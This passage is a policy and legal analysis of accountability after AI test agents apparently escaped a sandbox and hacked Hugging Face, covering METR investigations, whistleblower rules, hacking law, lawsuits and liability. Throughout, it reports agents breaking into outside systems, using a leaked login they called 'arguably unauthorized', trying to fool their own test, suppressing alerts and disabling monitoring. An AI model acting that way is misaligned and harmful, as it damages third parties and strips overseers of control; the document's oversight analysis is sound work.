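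METR's own proposal, as The Decoder summarises it, goes much further. Labs would keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them. They could run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for rewarded examples of similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, they would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappeared. They would also judge whether the lab's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter inquiries to establish the basic facts first.

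In May 2026, before the July attack, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's proposal is mainly about why models misbehave, but to hold a company accountable, an investigator would also need the emails, alerts and approvals that show what people at the company knew and decided.

Preparing for an outside inquiry can uncover facts that a lab's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR. Its earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed the batch containing it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

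### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR examines Anthropic's claims about risk without waiting for an accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models with aims their developer did not intend) from very low to low. Three METR researchers checked the new estimate two months later.

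In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

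The terms were in some ways worse than OpenAI's. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. To its credit, Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. Still, the public learned of the criticism because Anthropic allowed it. Such scrutiny may also affect what a company publishes. After METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in May, it issued an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

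On 15 October, five days before the August report's review came out, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access" so that outsiders can understand Anthropic's systems about as well as its staff do. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

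In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was at least free to tell readers this. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

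In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September, in a personal capacity, that outside scientists should not have to rely on an evaluator's judgement. She finds most of the labs' safety claims too vague to verify, and wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, scientists who face the danger without sharing in the profits could help set standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly to the labs. Her investigation at OpenAI came closer to this ideal than METR's later assessment at Anthropic. There may be a trade-off between access and publication, because the deeper evaluators go into a company, the more of what they see is a trade secret.

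Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some lab staff and that some of its own staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, ties that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

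The point about authority is correct, because Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The social ties are also a fair concern, but METR's criticisms suggest that these ties have not made it timid, and most people with the necessary expertise have friends at a lab. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. More evaluators would ease the staff shortage, but Anthropic would still choose all of them.

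### What a public accident investigator would add

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport, and it does not need an invitation to do so. Its investigators can enter the site, examine wreckage and records, and subpoena witnesses. Airlines and manufacturers lend it their experts, but they may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and they do not write the conclusions.

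The board determines the probable cause of an accident without deciding who is liable. Federal law bars people from using the board's final reports in lawsuits for damages, but they can use factual evidence its investigators gathered. The board publishes its findings with recommendations, which it cannot force anyone to follow. The Department of Transportation must, however, reply formally within 90 days to any recommendation it receives.

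| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR's October review of Anthropic | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the investigator | OpenAI | Anthropic | The law gives the board the job |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions and fixed dates | One section of Anthropic's risk report | The board decides |
| Access | Records and interviews that OpenAI granted, but not the main model | The internal version of the report | Compulsory |
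| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact | Anthropic could redact or veto | The board, within legal limits on secrets |
| Pay | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | Public money |

Compulsory access and the NTSB's way of handling secrets would both work well in AI investigations. The NTSB is not allowed to release cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. It can also disclose a trade secret when public safety requires it, normally after hearing the company's objections. An AI investigator with the same power could decide for itself whether details of a model's training were too sensitive to publish.

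Most airliners must carry flight recorders that can survive a crash. The equivalent for a lab would be complete logs, stored where its AI agents cannot reach them. The lab would also have to preserve any model involved in a serious accident so that investigators could run it again under controlled conditions.

Separating cause from blame is more difficult. It encourages people to talk, and the staff who let the June run continue might explain themselves more freely to an investigator who could not punish their employer. But aviation has a regulator and well-established compensation law to deal with fault. An AI board without similar institutions alongside it might explain an accident very well and leave nobody answerable for it. In the EU, the AI Office combines the two roles. It can demand evidence and examine models, but it also prepares cases for fines, so companies have reason to answer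 it cautiously.

A plane crash is easy to recognise, but an AI board would have to pick the serious accidents out of thousands of security incidents. It would need a simple rule, such as investigating every case in which a model breaks into an outsider's system. Air accident investigators can also compare an aircraft with its certified design, but there is no agreed standard for training a safe model. Some causes may stay unknown, as Anthropic found when it searched its training for a single explanation. A full NTSB investigation often takes more than a year. A lab would probably have replaced the model by then, so an AI board would need to publish early findings within weeks.

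In 2022 the US government created a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It studied major breaches but could not subpoena evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI board would be better protected if Congress created it by law and gave it its powers and its own budget.

### What employees can reveal

An investigator with a subpoena still has to know what to ask for, and often only an employee can tell them. OpenAI staff, for example, told Reuters how long the company had known about the German wiki incident. But employees who speak up can lose their jobs, and the law protects them only in certain circumstances.

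California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can take their concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and brief their directors every quarter.

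If an employee sues and shows they were punished partly for speaking up, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This protection is strong, but it might not have covered someone who was worried about OpenAI's message board in May. A researcher outside the safety and security teams might not qualify, and even someone who did would have had to connect notes in a package store with a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it mainly protects reports of suspected violations of law, and much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the attack may not have been illegal.

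Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It covers employees and contractors in any role. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Anyone who lost a job for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not take those rights away. Unlike SB 53, the bill has no threshold of 50 casualties, so an engineer who believed that agents were about to break into other companies would have a much better claim to protection.

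Labs have legitimate reasons to limit what staff disclose. An employee who talks to a journalist may expose an unrepaired flaw or a trade secret, or may have misunderstood a test. These risks justify directing reports to officials who can keep them confidential, but not limiting protection to safety staff, because the first person to notice that an agent has escaped may be an engineer whose package store has just crashed.

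## Whether hacking laws apply when no person intended the hack

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that a person who had done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face could expect criminal charges. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the attack, they would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. Johnson (2026), who quotes Ohm in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found other experts much less sure that the law covers such cases. Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*), and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this one.

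### What the two laws require

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main federal hacking law. It protects almost any computer connected to the internet. California has its own hacking law, section 502 of the state's Penal Code. Each contains several offences, and these fit the July attack best:

| Offence | What the defendant must have done | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
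| CFAA, taking information | Accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtained information | Intended the access |
| CFAA, damage through code | Sent code or commands that damaged a computer | Knew of the sending and intended the damage |
| CFAA, damage after a break-in | Accessed a computer without authorisation and damaged it | Intended the access; a more serious version also requires recklessness about the damage |
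| Section 502, access | Accessed a computer without permission, or caused such access | Knew |
| Section 502, data | Accessed a computer and took, copied or used data without permission | Knew |
| Section 502, contaminant | Introduced code designed to alter, damage or transmit data without the owner's permission | Knew |

The agents used leaked logins, ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private code, which easily matches the middle column. Proving the required state of mind is harder. Justice Department policy requires federal prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not connect the company with the break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not look to the CFAA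 for a charge "as the statute exists today".

Section 502 suits AI agents better because it also covers someone who *causes* the access, which a company can do without any employee touching the victim's computer. The company must still cause the access knowingly, which in California means knowing the facts that make the act an offence. OpenAI could therefore defend itself by saying it did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face, but not by saying it did not know the law.

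Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI, and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled part of the early internet. He said he had not meant to do damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he intend the access, not the damage. Morris had written the worm to get into other people's computers, but misjudged how fast it would spread. OpenAI gave its agents test programs to attack, so it can argue that it did not intend the access, a defence that Morris lacked.

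### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Companies have no minds, so courts attribute to them what their people knew and intended. The most direct approach would be to find an employee who knew enough. OpenAI staff had noticed forbidden internet access in May and an attack on the company's own network in June. The ExploitGym paper, which had OpenAI co-authors, also reported in May that agents strayed from their assigned targets. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in those trials, but 90 of them did not count because the model had used a different flaw from the one assigned. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its models might behave this way.

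A lab can know that its agents tend to stray without knowing that they are inside a particular stranger's computer. A car maker knows that some of its customers will run people over, but that does not make it guilty of each death. Kajunju's argument is weakest for the July attack, which made the danger public, and it will get stronger with every incident.

Courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI monitored many of its other training runs but not these tests, and a plaintiff could argue that it left the monitors off to avoid finding out. The plaintiff would need evidence of that motive, because neglect is not enough. Nobody has published such evidence.

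Recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, better describes the decision to restart the tests on 7 July, two days after OpenAI found an administrator-level takeover. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, as saying that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". But under the CFAA, prosecutors must first prove an intentional break-in, and recklessness then matters only for the damage. Section 502 requires knowledge throughout. And if, as OpenAI says, the leaders who handled the July response did not know about or understand the agents' message board, they could not have consciously ignored that warning.

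Ohm's comparison with an employee suggests a bolder approach, which is to treat an AI agent as an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on another's behalf. A company is criminally liable for a crime an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts have applied this rule even when the employee disobeyed company policy. If the rule covered AI agents, OpenAI would be at serious risk of criminal liability, because one of its agents wrote that using a leaked login was "arguably unauthorized" and then used it anyway.

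The law usually treats a computer program as a tool, and only a person or organisation can be an agent in the legal sense. A ruling in August by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, supports this view. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shops on Amazon for users, and a district court had ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off the site. The Ninth Circuit rejected that order. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that the judges treated a person, not the software, as the one accessing the computer, and that it is hard to decide which person. A shopper who sends an agent to Amazon is an obvious candidate, but no one told OpenAI's agents to go to Hugging Face.

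Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an AI agent can intend something, its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Another weakness in the employee comparison is that the July agents were trying to fool OpenAI's own test, which would not obviously benefit the company.

A prosecutor could instead combine what different employees knew. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, partly on the principle that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. This principle would help in a case against OpenAI, where different people knew different parts of the warning. Other courts have resisted the idea. In 2010 an appeals court in Washington rejected it as a way to prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. Combining what employees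 knew also cannot establish an intention that none of them had. And nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff, even collectively, knew of an attack on Hugging Face in early July.

The public evidence does not seem sufficient for a CFAA conviction over the July attack. Section 502 gives a civil plaintiff a better chance, since it covers causing access and the plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Even then, the plaintiff would probably have to find a message showing that staff suspected the agents were attacking outsiders.

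### What California's ban on blaming the AI changes

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The responsibility gap would otherwise offer that defence.

Section 1714.46 removes the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but someone who sues under section 502 must still show that the defendant acted knowingly. OpenAI could deny this without mentioning autonomy, by saying that no one at the company knew about the attack. The two arguments overlap, since the staff were unaware of the attack partly because the agents had acted by themselves. The most sensible reading is that section 1714.46 makes the company answerable for what its agents did without attributing the agents' thoughts to it.

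A defendant can also still dispute whether its conduct caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The section does not apply in a criminal trial because it covers only harm to a plaintiff. It will therefore matter more in ordinary negligence claims, where the plaintiff has to prove carelessness rather than knowledge.

### The two lawsuits against OpenAI

Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff. Both hacking laws let a victim sue for its losses, and section 502 gives that right specifically to the owner or lessee of the computer or data. But Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Instead, a non-profit and the State of California have each sued OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation.

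| | LASST | State of California |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026, San Francisco Superior Court | 16 November 2026, in the same court |
| Right to sue | Must have lost money or property itself | The attorney general may sue for the public |
| Claims | Unfair competition, based largely on breaches of section 502 | Public nuisance and unfair competition |
| Remedies sought | Injunctions and legal fees, but no damages | An injunction, an end to the nuisance, surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation |
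| OpenAI's answer | The suit is "completely without merit" | The suit "appears to single out" OpenAI over a problem every major lab has identified |

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, does not own the computers that the agents entered, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices that cost them money or property. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours explaining the attack to officials, campaigners and the public instead of working on other projects. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association, provided that the group had not spent the time on the lawsuit itself. LASST therefore has a decent argument, though OpenAI can reply that such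 briefings are an AI safety group's normal work.

Most of LASST's facts come from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation. LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off its filters, gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended, and resumed testing two days after taking its compromised package store offline. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI staff or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST also quotes METR's finding that some agents recognised their conduct as unethical, but this helps its case only if the court attributes the agents' reasoning to OpenAI.

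The main injunction LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. The law already forbids that. If agents escaped again without anyone at OpenAI knowing, the company could say that it had not broken the order either. LASST also wants a ban on knowingly using unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. This second ban could apply even then, because OpenAI knows how it sets up its tests.

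California has avoided much of this difficulty. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests while failing to follow its own internal policies and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

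Bonta alleges a much wider problem than one break-in. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. He subpoenaed the company in September and says he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, adds allegations that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

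Neither of Bonta's claims requires proof that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face. A business can break the Unfair Competition Law by making statements that are likely to deceive the public, even if it did not mean to. This makes the state's case stronger than LASST's. The nuisance claim is less certain. A public nuisance must interfere substantially and unreasonably with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people, and the usual examples are pollution and blocked roads. OpenAI can point out that the July attack did limited damage and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards. Bonta responds by pointing to the risk of future attacks. He cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the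 Hugging Face hack*).

The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once, the maximum would be $200,000. If it counted each misleading statement to a customer, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that large because the company had sent out so many deceptive materials.

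OpenAI is right that other labs have had similar incidents, but that does not show that its own statements were accurate. In another lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits accuse OpenAI and its rivals Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX of building systems that the companies cannot reliably control. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of the non-profits' lawyers.

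The cases against OpenAI are at an early stage, and the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations. If either case gets far enough, the plaintiff can demand internal emails and question staff under oath. That could show why OpenAI let the June test run continue, a question METR's investigation did not examine.

### Whether anyone should face prosecution

Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI before it knew whose agents were responsible. By 24 September the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the labs' break-ins, according to Tucker, though it often keeps its inquiries secret and could be running one. But its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", which would exclude OpenAI on the known facts. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said more generally that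 his department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law. Prosecutors had filed no charges against OpenAI by mid-October (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*).

It is hard to say whom prosecutors would charge. Saunders wrote in *AIPolitics 25* that there was "no obvious defendant". An engineer who misconfigured the sandbox made a mistake, and neither hacking law punishes mistakes. The staff who let the June run continue knew about an attack on OpenAI's own network, not on someone else's. The leaders who oversaw the restart had more power to prevent the attack but apparently knew less.

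US law occasionally convicts executives for harm they did not know about. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had left the cleaning to others. That rule comes from food and drug law, where prosecutors need not prove knowledge. Congress could write a similar rule for dangerous AI tests, which would give executives a strong reason to ask questions before approving one. It would also punish people for failures that their staff had hidden from them, so prison would be too harsh a penalty.

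Prosecutors could charge the company itself, but a fine would barely affect it. The usual maximum for a company convicted of a federal felony is $500,000, or twice the financial gain or loss if that is more. Court supervision would probably do more to change its behaviour. After a gas pipeline explosion in California killed eight people, a court convicted the utility PG&E of safety violations and obstructing investigators. The court fined PG&E only $3 million but put it on probation for five years, during which the judge questioned the company closely about its safety work. A similar sentence could let a judge examine how a lab runs its tests.

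The best argument against prosecution is that it would discourage labs from looking for and disclosing incidents. LASST drew much of its complaint from a report that OpenAI chose to publish, and Anthropic found its own incidents by voluntarily searching old records. If disclosure led to a conviction, other labs' lawyers would advise them to search and publish less. The Justice Department already partly addresses this problem by offering not to prosecute companies that promptly report their own crimes, cooperate and repair the damage. But the offer works only if companies believe they might otherwise face charges.

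Criminal law is much better suited to punishing a cover-up than a hack that no person intended. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, for hiding a data breach from federal regulators. In such a case, prosecutors can identify a person, a decision and a guilty state of mind without deciding what an AI model intended. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI committed a comparable crime, and keeping quiet is not illegal when there is no duty to speak. But the threat of such charges would encourage disclosure.

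Existing law still doesn't cover a lab that runs a test knowing that a break-in is likely but not intending one. Britain may have the same gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence there to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. In the US, Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Bailey doubts that rewriting the law for AI would help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply to every technology equally.

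A narrow recklessness offence could meet Bailey's objection by covering any software that can break into computers by itself. It would apply to people who knew such software had already escaped and ran it again without taking reasonable steps to contain it. Negligence should remain a matter for civil courts, because engineers who fear prison for an honest mistake will be slow to report it. For the 7 July restart, prosecutors would have to prove that the people who approved it knew about the earlier escapes. They could look for proof in emails and meeting records.

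## Who should pay for the harm: negligence, strict liability and insurance

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, so no court is deciding who should pay for its losses. If it did sue, its most natural claim would be negligence, the legal term for carelessness. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* identifies negligence as the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers in the US. Hugging Face would have a good case that OpenAI was careless, but it could still lose because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses.

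### What reasonable care would have required

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, and so caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

To decide whether a defendant breached its duty of care, US courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting another week and switching on the monitors would have cost OpenAI $1 million and cut the chance of a $10 million break-in from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. These precautions would have reduced the average loss by $2 million, so skipping them would have been careless. Juries rarely get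 such exact figures, and mostly decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

Before restarting its tests on 7 July, a careful lab would at least have found out how its agents had taken over the package store and checked whether the rebuilt store still offered a way onto the internet. It would also have run the monitors that OpenAI already used elsewhere, and none of these precautions required new research.

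Labs have no settled safety standards, which makes negligence harder to prove, as the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). But common practice is only evidence of reasonable care. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court said that a whole industry could lag in adopting new safety equipment. A lab would therefore have a poor defence if it argued that its rivals' sandboxes were also insecure.

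A lab's promises can also count against it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts would consider voluntary commitments and actual practices, including practices revealed only under subpoena. On that view, the accepted standard already includes thorough testing records and a plan for halting work that is too risky. Safety frameworks could matter in court even where no regulator enforces them.

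According to Lawfare, breaking a safety statute can be strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, but only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. California's SB 53 is mostly about disasters, so it would not help Hugging Face much. A plaintiff in California also generally could not prove negligence by pointing to precautions that OpenAI took afterwards, such as its 30-minute rule for severe alerts. Courts exclude such evidence so that companies are not afraid to fix things.

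The evidence should mainly concern what people did. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour, and neglect the design of the test and management's decisions, risk helping the company build its defence. In a negligence case, they would also be examining the wrong conduct, since the model owes nobody a duty of care.

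Outsiders often can't see those decisions. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without studying its software. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar inference for AI. If a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, the jury could find the developer negligent without further proof. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful.

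Causation is fairly simple to prove for the July attack, because a sealed network would have stopped it. It would be harder to prove if the alleged fault were poor safety training, since nobody could be sure that better training would have changed what the agents did. Courts sometimes relax the burden of proof. In 1998 Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, ruled that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In California, OpenAI could not argue in its defense that its AI had acted autonomously.

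### Why a careless lab might owe nothing

Hugging Face mostly lost money and staff time. Lawyers call such losses pure economic loss when they do not follow from an injury to the claimant's body or property. Negligence law seldom covers them unless the two sides have a contract or some other special relationship. If an agent had instead shut down a hospital's ventilators, the patients could have relied on the ordinary duty to avoid causing foreseeable physical injury.

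The main reason is fear of endless claims. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. If an attack took Hugging Face offline, many developers who rely on it could likewise claim to have lost money.

Hugging Face has a better argument than those developers would, because the agents broke into its own systems. It could argue that they damaged its property, since it could no longer trust the machines and had to rebuild them. But in 2003 the same court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of emails to its staff. That claim was for trespass, not negligence, but the court rejected it because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. OpenAI's agents did far more than send emails, so a court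 could go either way.

Ramakrishnan describes a nearly identical case, in which a malfunctioning model keeps entering a company's database. It causes no tangible harm, but the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to create agents that do things which would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. He finds some support in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely financial. The court stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee might commit fraud. A lab whose agents have just attacked its own network has similar reason to know that they might attack again.

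This seems a fair extension of the law, and courts could keep it narrow by recognizing a duty only to those whose systems an agent enters. A commenter on *We should push for no fault liability*, a forum post about the attack, argued that negligence is the right framework because it already makes OpenAI pay for the damage. That is a good argument, but it holds only if courts accept a duty like the one Ramakrishnan proposes.

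### Whether testing is abnormally dangerous

Strict liability, which requires no fault, goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s in which a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine workings and flooded his neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the case with OpenAI's escape, but explains that English law now confines the rule to isolated escapes from land. The rule is therefore unlikely to cover an agent that gets out through a package store.

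US courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI belongs among them, partly because its makers admit that they do not know what it can do. A week after OpenAI's admission, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, called the attack a perfect example. Many courts weigh six factors, which come from an influential summary of US tort law, the Second Restatement. Applied to tests of a frontier model's hacking skills, they point in different directions:

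| Factor | For strict liability | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people or property | Tests at several labs have hit real targets | Irregular says incidents were rare, and the known losses are mostly financial |
| The harm is likely to be great | Agents with the same skills could disable a hospital | The July attack did modest damage |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Labs cannot reliably predict or steer their agents | Cutting the test off from the internet would have prevented the attack |
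| The activity is uncommon | Few companies test such capable models with filters off | Security firms run hacking exercises every day, and capable models are spreading |
| The place is unsuitable | The test machines had a route to the internet | Location means little for cloud computers |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | The victims never agreed to take part | The public benefits from knowing what a model can do before its release |

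The third factor, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, is the biggest problem for the plaintiff. Dynamite can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the blaster is, but the 2026 break-ins mostly happened because someone left a connection open. The newer Third Restatement is even harder for the plaintiff to satisfy. It requires a highly significant risk of *physical* harm that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care, and it excludes any activity in common use. Porcaro concedes that the traditional focus on physical harm is a problem. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

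Legislatures could still impose strict liability. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer would then pay for all the harm its models cause while receiving only part of the benefit. The developer might, for example, make a medical chatbot refuse useful questions. The objection is strong for products that the public uses, but much weaker for an internal test in which the model ends up on a stranger's servers. A careful lab would rarely have to pay, and a lab that could not afford to compensate its victims should reconsider running the test.

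Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether courts would question a lab's decision to run a test at all. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that after a car crash, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects them to treat AI the same way. Ramakrishnan cites a judge's remark in an English case about a stray cricket ball, that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. If Ramakrishnan is right, a jury could find that OpenAI should not have restarted its tests, whatever precautions it took.

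Strict liability can weaken accountability, though, because a plaintiff who does not have to prove fault has less reason to search a lab's emails and question its staff. Victims might get their money sooner, but the public would learn less about what went wrong. That is a reason to combine strict liability with a compulsory investigation.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Even strict liability fails for the largest risks. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company that kills a million people will go bankrupt long before it compensates the families. Past that point, a worse disaster costs the company nothing more. Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, wants courts to make developers pay for these risks earlier, when a model does limited harm in a way that reveals a much greater danger. The developer would pay for the actual harm, plus punitive damages for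 the uninsurable risk it took.

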